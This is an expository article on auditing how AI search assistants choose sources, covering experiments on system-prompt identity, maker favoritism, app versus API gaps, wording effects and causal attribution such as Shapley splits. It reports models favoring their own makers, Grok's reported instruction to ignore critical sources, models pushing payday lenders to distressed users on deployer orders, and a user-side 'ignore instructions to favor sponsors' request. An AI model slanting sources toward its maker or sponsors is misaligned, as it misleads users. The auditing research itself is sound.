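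The experiments also tested word association and evaluation, not which sources a model chooses. In the evaluation tasks, models rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated the chatbot's safety at 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When identified as Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. The rating of the same chatbot description therefore depended on the identity GPT-4o was given. A model might treat a company's web pages the same way, but showing this would require giving it matched pages from OpenAI and Google under each identity and recording which it cites.

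Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, came closer to how people use assistants. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favorable the answers were, and the researchers estimated how much more favorable each company's models were toward their own maker, after adjusting for the model, the story, the wording of the request and the judge. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favorable to it and entirely unfavorable to the others:

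| Maker | Estimated partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. When the researchers asked how the story should affect their dealings with xAI, Grok 4.3 recommended no change and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". The researchers picked this answer because it was unusually favorable, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its own maker.

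Finke and Casper say their results don't show what causes the bias. A company might have deliberately trained or prompted its models to protect it, or caused the bias by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed the bias on its own after learning its identity. Lehr and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. If Grok went easier on OpenAI when its prompt identified it as ChatGPT, its bias would depend on the identity it was given, not on a fixed preference for xAI.

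### When the system prompt isn't visible

Most deployers don't show users the system prompt, so an auditor has to look for its effects. One way is to send the same questions to the consumer app, which includes the deployer's prompt, and to the API, where the auditor can control the prompt. If the two behave differently, the auditor can add the suspected line to the API's system prompt and check whether the difference disappears. Lehr and colleagues found the effect of the identity line this way.

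Giving the API a chatbot app's supposed system prompt doesn't always close the gap between their results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the app and API versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine standard tests, without web search. The apps scored 3.4 points lower on average. Supposed system prompts for five of the systems were circulating publicly. Adding them to the API reduced the average size of the gap, counting differences in either direction, only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

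However, the prompts made the API's answers less consistent between runs, bringing them close to the apps' level. The prompts therefore seem to explain some of the difference in consistency but almost none of the difference in accuracy. Even this is uncertain, because the circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the apps could also use a slightly different version of the model or process its answers afterward.

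The API and the app can also cite different sources because of how they search. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only half of their API requests. It cited 31 different sites in the whole audit, while the ChatGPT app cited 641 in its English answers alone. An auditor who attributed this gap to the system prompt would overlook how often the API model didn't search. Requiring it to search every time would remove that difference, but not differences in the search tool itself.

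*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which covers ChatGPT versions 5.2 to 5.5, found that OpenAI's API only partly reproduced the app's sources. The API matched the app's websites better than its exact pages, so it works better to compare them by site. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, points out that apps and APIs reveal different parts of the search process, so what counts as a source may differ between their citation lists.

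The auditor also needs to compare the app with itself and the API with itself, to measure how often two runs of the same system disagree. Encarnación and colleagues did this for answers to multiple-choice safety questions with search on. Two runs of the app disagreed 5.9% of the time and two runs of the API 8.7%, while an app run and an API run disagreed 11.3% of the time. Most of the disagreement between app and API was therefore ordinary variation between runs.

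The gap between a chatbot's app and its API can also vary by model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 differed much less between the two.

### Published prompts, recited prompts and changes over time

Some deployers publish their system prompts. xAI began publishing Grok's after an unauthorized change to its prompt in May 2025 led Grok to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). An auditor can run a published prompt through the API, remove one line at a time and measure how the model's responses change.

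The published system prompt may not be the one in use. After Grok posted antisemitic content in July 2025, xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

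Asking the model to recite its prompt is even less reliable. A commenter on the Grok 4 prompt that Willison posted thought it was incomplete because it didn't describe the model's tools. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to show its prompt to one user but gave another what looked like part of it. Willison warned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and repeated it. Turning search off and asking in several fresh conversations would help rule this out. Even if the text is the same each time, it may leave out something the deployer told the model not to reveal.

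The absence of Musk's name from the recited July prompt is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against an explicit instruction. xAI didn't mention such an instruction in its explanation either, which strengthens the evidence, although the company had an interest in describing the behavior as unintended.

An auditor can also detect a change without seeing any prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test for this:

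1. Ask the same open-ended questions several times on two dates.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, average the embeddings for each date, and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. Randomly exchange answers between the dates, keeping each question's answers together, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled answers are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If this happens in less than 5% of shuffles, the model's answers have probably changed.

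One test on Grok 4 compared xAI's published prompt with a copy that added a conservative Christian worldview. It detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in the 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. On GPT-4o with various religious prompts, it detected 73 of 77 changes and raised one false alarm in the 23 comparisons with no change.

The test shows that something changed, but not what or why. Even a typing error in the system prompt can trigger it, and so could a new version of the model. It would also miss a skew present since the first measurement. An auditor who ran it every day at the 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year, so daily monitoring needs a stricter threshold. To look for changes in sources, the auditor could compare the sites cited on the two dates instead of the text of the answers.

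These tests can only be run while the model is available. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, but couldn't determine why. Grok 3 was xAI's newest model when users found the instruction to ignore critical sources. It is no longer available, so nobody can run it with and without that instruction.

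## How the user's wording changes the sources

The model receives the user's message together with the system prompt, so the user's wording can change the sources too. Suppose one person asks whether intermittent fasting is healthy and another asks whether it is dangerous. The model may write different search queries for the two questions and get different pages, as Grok did when Willison reworded his question about Israel and Palestine. Or it may get the same pages both times and choose the ones that fit each question's slant.

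If the sources change because the model writes different search queries, a deployer could have it search for both benefits and risks. More searching won't help much if the model chooses different sources from the same search results.

### Freezing the pages or the question

To separate the two routes, a tester can save the pages that each wording brings back, turn search off, and give the model every combination of question and pages. Suppose the model cites a hospital's website at these rates:

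| | Pages found for "healthy" | Pages found for "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether fasting is healthy | 40% | 25% |
| Asked whether fasting is dangerous | 35% | 20% |

In normal use, only the 40% and 20% rates would occur. Changing only the question lowers the rate by 5 points, and changing only the pages lowers it by 15, so three-quarters of the 20-point drop comes from the search. The two effects add up to the full drop only because changing the question has the same effect with either set of pages.

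The tester should remove the original search queries from the saved record, since a model could infer the user's wording from a search for "dangers of fasting". The tester should also run several searches for each wording, because queries vary by chance. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same prompt on three AI search engines and found that pairs with more similar search queries also had more similar sources. This correlation supports the first route. It also means that sources shift through the queries even when the wording stays the same.

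Xiao and Yu's experiment, in which the user's message sometimes included a wrong guess, comes close to the full test. The guess harmed OpenAI's models mainly through their searches, but it affected some other models at a later step. With the guess, Qwen3-Next's searches found evidence for the correct answer only 9.5 percentage points less often, but the model opened that evidence 32.5 points less often, and its accuracy fell 34 points. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the evidence, but in 45% of the trials where it did, it still gave a wrong answer that mentioned the user's guess.

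For agents that open pages, it is better to freeze the list of search results than the full text of the pages. A tester who froze the full text would miss Qwen3-Next's problem, because the model would no longer have to decide which pages to open.

The search tool in this experiment matched keywords, so any query containing the guessed name favored documents that contained it. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't distinguish a search for confirming evidence from simple repetition of the name. A search engine that matches by meaning might show a smaller effect.

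Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30, although GLM-5 opened opposing evidence hardly more often. MiniMax opened it 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so finding better sources doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well.

### Positive and negative questions

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) kept the topic the same while changing the wording. They wrote three versions of each of 157 yes/no questions about baby care and pregnancy. For example, they asked whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. They sent all 471 versions to Google in April 2025.

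The wording affected whether an AI Overview appeared. Google showed one for 86.6% of the negative versions, 86.0% of the neutral ones and 76.4% of the positive ones. The effect was larger for featured snippets, boxes that usually quote a single page. These appeared for 48.4% of negative versions and 24.8% of neutral ones. A site can therefore lose its place at the top of the results without another site replacing it, because Google shows no box.

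Hu and colleagues found no significant link between the user's wording and the kinds of websites cited, such as health sites or shops. This comparison wouldn't detect a switch from one health site to another.

They also checked whether positive questions got positive answers. Among the 118 questions for which all three versions produced an overview, the tone of the answers was not significantly associated with the tone of the questions ($p = 0.08$). Earlier audits that didn't control for topic had reported that AI answers echo the user's slant. But people probably ask more negative questions about things that really are harmful, so questions and answers would match in tone even if the wording had no effect.

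Still, a $p$-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that there is no effect. The test treated the 354 answers as unrelated, although they came in sets of three on the same topic. A matched comparison could probably detect a smaller effect. The test also left out the 39 questions for which at least one version produced no overview, and these may be the most sensitive to wording.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a much larger difference but didn't control for topic. Among 55,393 trending searches, Google showed an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. People tend to phrase some topics as questions and type others as a bare name, so part of this gap may come from the topic. Length also matters, since the rate for searches that weren't questions rose from 9.9% for a single word to 38.7% for six or more. A controlled version would enter each topic both as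 a question and as a keyword phrase of the same length.

### Political slant and stated identity

For *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), Poudel and Weninger searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 57 debate topics in September 2024. They searched for each topic alone, with "Biden" added, and with "Trump" added. These are ordinary search engines, so the experiment covers only the retrieval route.

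On all three, adding "Trump" brought back more left-leaning outlets than adding "Biden" or no name. The effect was small. The test statistics imply that the added name explains only about 0.6% of the variation in the outlets' political scores:

$$\frac{2 \times 15.01}{2 \times 15.01 + 5143} \approx 0.006$$

Poudel and Weninger suggest that the search engines may be balancing the slant of the query, or that left-leaning outlets write more about Trump because partisan media concentrate on their opponents. The second explanation requires no bias in the ranking. The two names also weren't equivalent, since Trump was running for president at the time and Biden had withdrawn. Even with the topic fixed, a search for gun control and Trump is partly a search about Trump.

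Stating the user's identity is a cleaner change, because the question stays the same. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash three user profiles that differed in ideology and political knowledge. They asked 33 template questions about each of 13 American and Japanese parties, for 3,861 answers in total. The profiles had little influence on the kinds of publishers cited.

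However, they grouped publishers by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. If a conservative profile led a model to replace one national newspaper with a more conservative one, both would probably be in the same group, and the results would show no change. Recording the political leaning of each cited outlet would show whether such replacements happen.

A user's political identity can change the content of the answers. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions to give accounts typical Republican or Democratic views on four issues, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican accounts, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic ones. The study didn't measure sources, and it used GPT-4o, which is now old. Still, an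 auditor who finds the same sources for every user shouldn't assume that they all get the same answer.

### Language and location

Nguyen and colleagues kept the topic the same across languages by having native speakers translate three mental health questions into six languages. They asked each question 30 times per language, spread over ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. English answers cited an average of 12.3 sources, and answers in the other languages averaged 9.2. Twi, a language of Ghana, had the lowest average, at 7.1. ChatGPT accounted for much of the gap. It averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and cited nothing in a third of its Twi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language.

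Translating a question can change both which pages a search finds and which of them the model cites. A search in Twi may find few pages, or the model may be less likely to cite English pages in a Twi answer. Giving the model the same pages with the question in each language would separate these explanations. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) compared the references that models cited in different languages, but it translated the evidence along with the question, so, as the paper acknowledges, its results don't isolate the effect of the question's language.

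Comparisons across languages also need a baseline for how much the sources vary when the same query is repeated. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) translated 100 product queries into five languages and measured the overlap in cited domains between each translation and the English original. In *From Stochastic to Stable*, two runs of the same query on Gemini overlapped by only about 0.30. If a translation and its original overlapped by 0.25, most of the difference could therefore be ordinary variation rather than an effect of language.

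The language of a question doesn't always change the sources much. Yang describes an audit of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 election, in which asking the same questions in different languages led mainly to English-language outlets from Britain and the US.

In practice, a user's language usually goes together with a location and a browsing history. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, added these features one at a time to automated browsers, or bots, that searched Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo:

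1. The first bots differed only in location: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York.
2. The second group also had their browsers set to the main local language.
3. The third group also visited 20 news pages before searching, to build up a browsing history.

The first two groups ran 27 searches about the Israel–Palestine conflict and 27 on general subjects, such as how to tie a tie. The researchers compared bots with different profiles, and they also compared bots with identical profiles to measure how much results varied by chance. Location changed the results, especially for searches about the conflict. The differences grew with each added feature, but the growth was statistically significant only on Google.

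This design measures the effect of adding each feature to the earlier ones. It can't isolate the effect of browser language, because no bot in New York used a browser set to Hebrew.

Another problem with the last step is that the third group ran only ten searches on each subject, chosen because they had shown the smallest differences between locations in the earlier steps. Some of those differences were probably small by luck and would have grown in any rerun, with or without a browsing history. The bots with no history that ran at the same time as the third group are the better comparison.

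### Asking for a comparison table

A user's wording can also counteract the deployer's instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a travel-booking assistant whose system prompt nudged it to favor airlines that sponsored the site. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500–700.

The researchers tested ten open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, running each model 100 times per condition. They then added one of four requests, each no longer than 30 tokens, to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

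| User's added request | Open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

This is a frozen-pages test because both flights were already in the prompt, so the wording could only affect the choice between them. The last request nearly eliminated the sponsor's advantage in every model except IBM's small Granite 4.0, which still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

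The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the last request also included a rule to pick the cheapest flight. That rule alone caused most of the effect. A request for a table without the rule would show how much the table contributes.

Maier and colleagues point out that the user had more influence than the deployer. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table cut it to zero. But only the user's request named price as the criterion, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

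Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, both OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial distress, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that these users can't be expected to shop around, so only safety training would protect them. They didn't add the four requests to these conversations, so it is unknown whether careful wording would have helped.

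It is also unclear whether the method would work for sources. A user could ask an assistant to list every page it found, with publisher and date, before it chooses which to rely on. That might weaken a preference for certain publishers, but it couldn't add pages the search didn't return.

### Bias and relevance

Different questions often need different sources. A person in crisis, for example, needs a helpline more than a journal article. In Nguyen and colleagues' English data, academic sources received 57% of citations for questions about how well treatments work, while nonprofits and advocacy groups received 42% of citations for questions about crisis help.

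One way to tell relevance from bias is to have people rate how well each set of pages answers each question, without knowing which question led to which pages. Let $U(q, D)$ be the average rating of pages $D$ for question $q$. The change of sources is relevant if each question's own pages serve it better:

$$U(q_1, D_1) > U(q_1, D_2) \quad \text{and} \quad U(q_2, D_2) > U(q_2, D_1)$$

If both sets of sources work equally well for both questions, the wording changed which publishers the system cited without helping either user. If one set is better for both questions, the wording that produced the other set led to worse sources.

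The wrong guesses in Xiao and Yu's paper belong in the last group. Searching for the name the user suggested is a sensible way to check it, but the guess changes neither the correct answer nor the evidence for it. Questions about whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants also have the same answer, so relevance can't easily explain why Google showed fewer overviews for the positive versions.

Questions about medications are harder to judge. They drew the largest share of commercial health sites in Nguyen and colleagues' audit, at 34%. These sites may be the best place to find drug prices, but they may also be better at search optimization.

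When a question is translated, the best sources can depend on where the user lives. ChatGPT and the other products often answered Spanish questions with Spanish-language pages from the US government, which suit a user in Texas better than one in Madrid. A Twi speaker who asks about suicidal thoughts may need a Ghanaian helpline that wouldn't help most English speakers. The Twi answer can therefore cite different sources from the English one, but it should still cite some.

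## Dividing a skew among causes that interact

Suppose an AI company signs a deal with a news outlet. It adds the outlet's pages to its search index and puts a favorable line about the outlet in its assistant's system prompt. The assistant now cites the outlet in 60% of its answers. To find out why, a tester at the company runs the same questions with every combination of the two changes:

| | Ordinary prompt | Favorable prompt |
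|---|---|---|
| Pages not added | 10% | 15% |
| Pages added | 20% | 60% |

Together, the prompt line and the pages raise the citation rate by 50 points. Removing the prompt line lowers the rate by 40 points and removing the pages lowers it by 45, a total of 85, which is more than the whole rise. Adding only the prompt line to the default raises the rate by 5 points, and adding only the pages raises it by 10, which leaves 35 points of the rise unexplained.

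Those 35 points are the interaction:

$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{prompt}} - Y_{\text{pages}} + Y_{\text{neither}} = 60 - 15 - 20 + 10 = 35$$

Suppose two changes to an AI system produce skews of 5 and 10 on their own, and their interaction adds another 35, for a total of 50. Adding each change separately to the original system gives effects that sum to only 15, because this misses the interaction. Removing each change separately from the system that has both gives effects of 40 and 45, which sum to 85 because the interaction is counted twice.

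An interaction like this could easily happen. Say the search returns a page from the outlet for 20% of questions before the company adds the pages, and for 80% afterward. With the favorable prompt, the model cites the outlet three-quarters of the time when it has such a page, so it cites the outlet on 15% of questions before the change and 60% after. With the ordinary prompt, it cites half of the original pages but only a quarter of the larger set, because many of the added pages are barely relevant, so the rates are 10% and 20%. The prompt line has little effect until the search returns the outlet's pages for enough questions.

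Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as the result of a "sufficient cause", a minimal set of conditions that together produce it. Removing any one condition prevents the disease. They give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer of 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. The percentages add up to more than 100% because cases that need both causes count toward each. In the same way, removing the prompt line would undo 80% of the outlet's rise, but the pages could still account for more than 20%.

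Whether two causes interact can depend on whether their effects are measured as ratios or as differences. In the cancer example, smoking multiplies the rate by 4, drinking by 3, and the two together by exactly 12, so there is no interaction in the ratios, but there is an interaction of 6 in the differences. For the news outlet, multiplying the ratios would give 10% × 1.5 × 2 = 30%, so the actual 60% shows an interaction on both scales.

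If neither change ever prevents a citation, the citation rates also give a minimum for how many answers need both changes. If $d$ is the number of answers per 100 in which either change alone would be enough to add the citation, then $35 + d$ answers need both. The prompt line alone adds only 5 citations, so $d$ is at most 5, and between 35 and 40 of the 50 extra citations need both changes. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, count cases this way for smoking and asbestos. In their hypothetical cohort, 21 of 35 cases need both exposures, and these 21 are included both in the 30 cases that removing smoking prevents and in the 25 that removing asbestos prevents.

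In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues that interacting causes of a single event have no quantitative shares. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's share by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

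### The Shapley split

It is still possible to choose a rule that makes the shares add up. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each player's share is its average contribution over random orders of arrival, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. With two causes there are only two orders:

| Order | Prompt line adds | Pages add |
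|---|---|---|
| Prompt line first | 5 | 45 |
| Pages first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 22.5 | 27.5 |

The averages add up to 50. For a set $N$ of $n$ causes, the share of cause $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the rise in the citation rate when only the causes in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those causes arrive before $i$.

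The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four assumptions, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total effect.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable causes get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if the effect is a sum of parts, each cause's share is the sum of its shares of the parts.
- **Null player:** a cause that never changes anything gets zero.

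For two causes, the proof starts by using linearity to divide the 50 points into three parts: 5 that need only the prompt line, 10 that need only the pages, and 35 that need both. Under the null-player assumption, the 5 points go to the prompt line and the 10 to the pages. Neither cause produces any of the 35 points alone, so the two are interchangeable there, and by symmetry each gets 17.5.

This equal split of the interaction is a convention, and the four measured citation rates are compatible with many other divisions. Splitting the 35 points in proportion to what each change does alone would bring the prompt line's total share to 16.7 points and the pages' to 33.3. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry assumption so that researchers can use what they know about the order of causes. If the tester counts only the order in which the prompt line comes first, the split is 5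 and 45. Running the assistant more times would make the four rates more precise, but it couldn't show which split is correct.

The Shapley shares also depend on how the tester lists the causes. Suppose that adding the pages took two steps, a license from the outlet and a technical feed, and that neither works without the other. If the tester counts these steps as separate causes, each of the three causes gets 16.7 points. The prompt line's share falls from 22.5 to 16.7, although nothing about the assistant has changed.

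A rule like this is a poor guide to fixing the skew, because removing the prompt line would lower the citation rate by 40 points, not 22.5. The tester can avoid the problem by giving the interaction its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does something similar for diseases, assigning weights that add up to 100% to different classes of causal mechanism. For the outlet, the prompt line alone would get 10% of the rise, the pages alone 20% and the combination 70%.

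### When either cause is enough

Now suppose the assistant cites the outlet in 60% of answers with the prompt line, the pages, or both, and in 10% with neither. Removing only one of them has no effect, so a tester who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers the rate by 50 points. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is also an interaction, with a size of 60 − 60 − 60 + 10 = −50 points.

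Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate the same problem with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, removing either one prevents it, so both are clearly causes. If either match is enough, the forest burns down whichever one we remove. Halpern and Pearl therefore check whether the fire depends on one match under a contingency, such as the other arsonist not dropping his. It does, so both matches are causes. For the tester, this means removing each change when the other is already absent.

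*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the definition by restricting the contingencies it allows. Under the revised definition, when either of two sources is enough to start a fire, the cause is the pair, and each source is only part of it.

The answer can also depend on how much detail the causal model includes. Suppose the deal falls apart, the outlet blocks the company's crawler, the company adds the outlet to its list of blocked domains, and the assistant stops citing it. Lifting only one block wouldn't restore the citations. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) describes a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Both throws count as causes if the model includes only the throws and the broken bottle, but adding which rock hits the bottle leaves only Suzy's throw as a cause.

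In the same way, both blocks count as causes in a model that includes only the two blocks and the missing citations. But if the crawler block had already emptied the index of the outlet's pages, the company's list had nothing to remove. In a model that includes this extra step, the crawler block is the only cause. The more detailed model describes the system better, but the simpler one is useful to someone who wants the outlet back in the answers, because it shows that both blocks must be removed.

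### When one cause acts through another

A prompt line can also affect the search. It might lead the model to put the outlet's name in its queries, as ChatGPT's prior led it to do with familiar brands, and the search would then return more of the outlet's pages. In that case, part of the prompt line's 40-point effect goes through retrieval.

To measure that part, the tester can combine each prompt with each set of search results, as in the test of the user's wording. Suppose the citation rates, with the added pages in the index, are:

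| | Results from the favorable prompt's searches | Results from the ordinary prompt's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable prompt when answering | 60% | 30% |
| Ordinary prompt when answering | 45% | 20% |

If the tester replaces the prompt first and the search results second, the prompt's direct effect is 15 points and its effect through the search is 25. In the opposite order, the direct effect is 10 points and the effect through the search is 30. Both splits add up to 40, and neither is more correct, because the prompt's direct effect depends on which pages the model has.

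The prompt line and the search results caused the citations together, so it would be a mistake to ask which one was the real cause. Lewontin gives an example in which a gene affects skin color, employers discriminate by skin color, and people with the gene earn less. A standard statistical analysis would show that economic success is partly heritable. That is true of the population studied, but the employers could end the effect without changing anyone's genes. Similarly, a company could stop its model from adding outlet names to queries without retraining it, even if the model learned to add them in training.

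### Testing every combination

To detect an interaction, a tester has to test combinations of causes. A factorial design tests all of them. Chen and Koudas used one when they masked brand names and publisher names independently. With $k$ causes that are each present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations, which is 4 for two causes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. At 400 runs per combination, five causes would take 12,800 runs.

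Interactions are also harder to measure than the average effect of one cause. In a design with two causes, the interaction's standard error is twice that of an average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes about four times as many runs. With 100 independent runs per combination, the 95% interval around the outlet's 35-point interaction would run from about 20 to 50 points, and a 10-point interaction could easily go undetected.

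Running only some of the combinations saves money but can make causes impossible to separate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes this point about scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools or divides up its tasks. If researchers use a scaffold on only one benchmark, they can't tell whether it has a general effect or just suits that benchmark. Similarly, if they compare only two assistants, each with its own prompt and its own index, they can't tell whether the prompt or the index caused a difference in source bias.

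Several factorial experiments on AI systems came out in 2026, but they measured the quality or safety of answers rather than source skew, so they don't show how often the causes of a skew interact.

In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested four features that developers add to systems that answer questions from documents. Running all 16 combinations of the features on 24 questions with two models took 768 runs, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each feature was on in half of the runs and off in the other half, so every run contributed to the estimate for every feature. Testing one feature at a time with groups of that size would have taken 1,920 runs and would not have revealed interactions between features.

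The effects were nearly additive. The largest interaction was between a check for missing information, which searches again if it finds a gap, and a feature that uses a document's table of contents to find relevant sections. The table-of-contents feature raised the score by 0.30 without the check and by only 0.06 with it, probably because both features fill some of the same gaps. The difference is −0.24, and Chong follows a common convention by reporting half of it, −0.12. By that measure, the outlet's interaction would be 17.5. Even Chong's largest interaction may be due to chance. It was the only one of 11 whose 95% interval excluded zero, and it shrank to −0.07 when two other AI models judged the answers.

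The effects of a system's parts can be additive for one outcome but not for another. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) combined three retrievers with two language models and asked 100 questions about criminal law. They measured whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. The table shows GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro with each retriever, in percentage points.

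| Retriever | Correct answers | Supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | −2 | −10 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | −1 | −9 |
| Kanon 2 Embedder | −2 | +2 |

The choice of retriever hardly affected the gap between the models in correct answers. In supported answers, GPT-5.2 was far behind with two retrievers and slightly ahead with Kanon 2, which Butler and Butler's company makes. Someone who tested only one retriever could have concluded either that GPT-5.2 was much worse at sticking to its sources or that it was about as good. The size of the interaction is very uncertain, because with 100 questions the 12-point difference between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about 11 points if the results are independent.

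Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that there isn't one. Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, tested whether the benefit of a reranker over keyword search changed with the answer format, such as whether the options were labeled A and B or X and Y. Du ran all eight combinations of three format choices in six settings. Du found no statistically reliable variation above the 1.5-point threshold in any setting, but in five of the six couldn't rule out interactions of that size among the format choices.

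### Why a share of variation is not an effect

Researchers often summarize this kind of data by calculating how much of the variation each cause explains. Suppose many companies use the assistant. Some have the prompt line, some have the pages, and the two choices are unrelated. If $p$ is the share of companies with the prompt line and $q$ the share with the pages, the variance of the citation rate across companies has three parts:

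$$V_{\text{prompt}} = p(1-p)(5+35q)^2$$

$$V_{\text{pages}} = q(1-q)(10+35p)^2$$

$$V_{\text{interaction}} = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\,35^2$$

The table shows each part as a share of the total.

| Companies with the prompt line | Companies with the pages | Prompt line explains | Pages explain | Interaction explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 85% | 5% |

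The assistant behaves the same way in all three rows, but the prompt line explains from 9% to 78% of the variation because the mix of companies differs. If every company had the pages, they would explain none of the variation, as with retrieval in ChatGPT's searches.

This was Lewontin's main objection to using the analysis of variance to study causes. Its results are local, meaning they depend on the range of genes and environments in the population sampled. He also showed that eliminating a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the first row, the total is 392 squared points. If every company added the pages, the pages would no longer be a source of variation, but the total would rise to 400 because the prompt line has a much larger effect when the pages are there.

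Rothman and Greenland make the same point with yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees only one develop the trait calls it genetic. A farmer who has only the susceptible strain, and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, calls it dietary. GPT-4o's preference for its own name may have a similar structure, with the identity line in the prompt directing a tendency the model learned in training. Someone who varied only the prompt would attribute the preference to the prompt, while someone who compared differently trained models under one prompt would attribute it to training.

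A cause can also explain very little of the overall variation and still have a large effect in a particular case. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, and analyzed 60,112 responses. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in whether responses were safe, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5%. But DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

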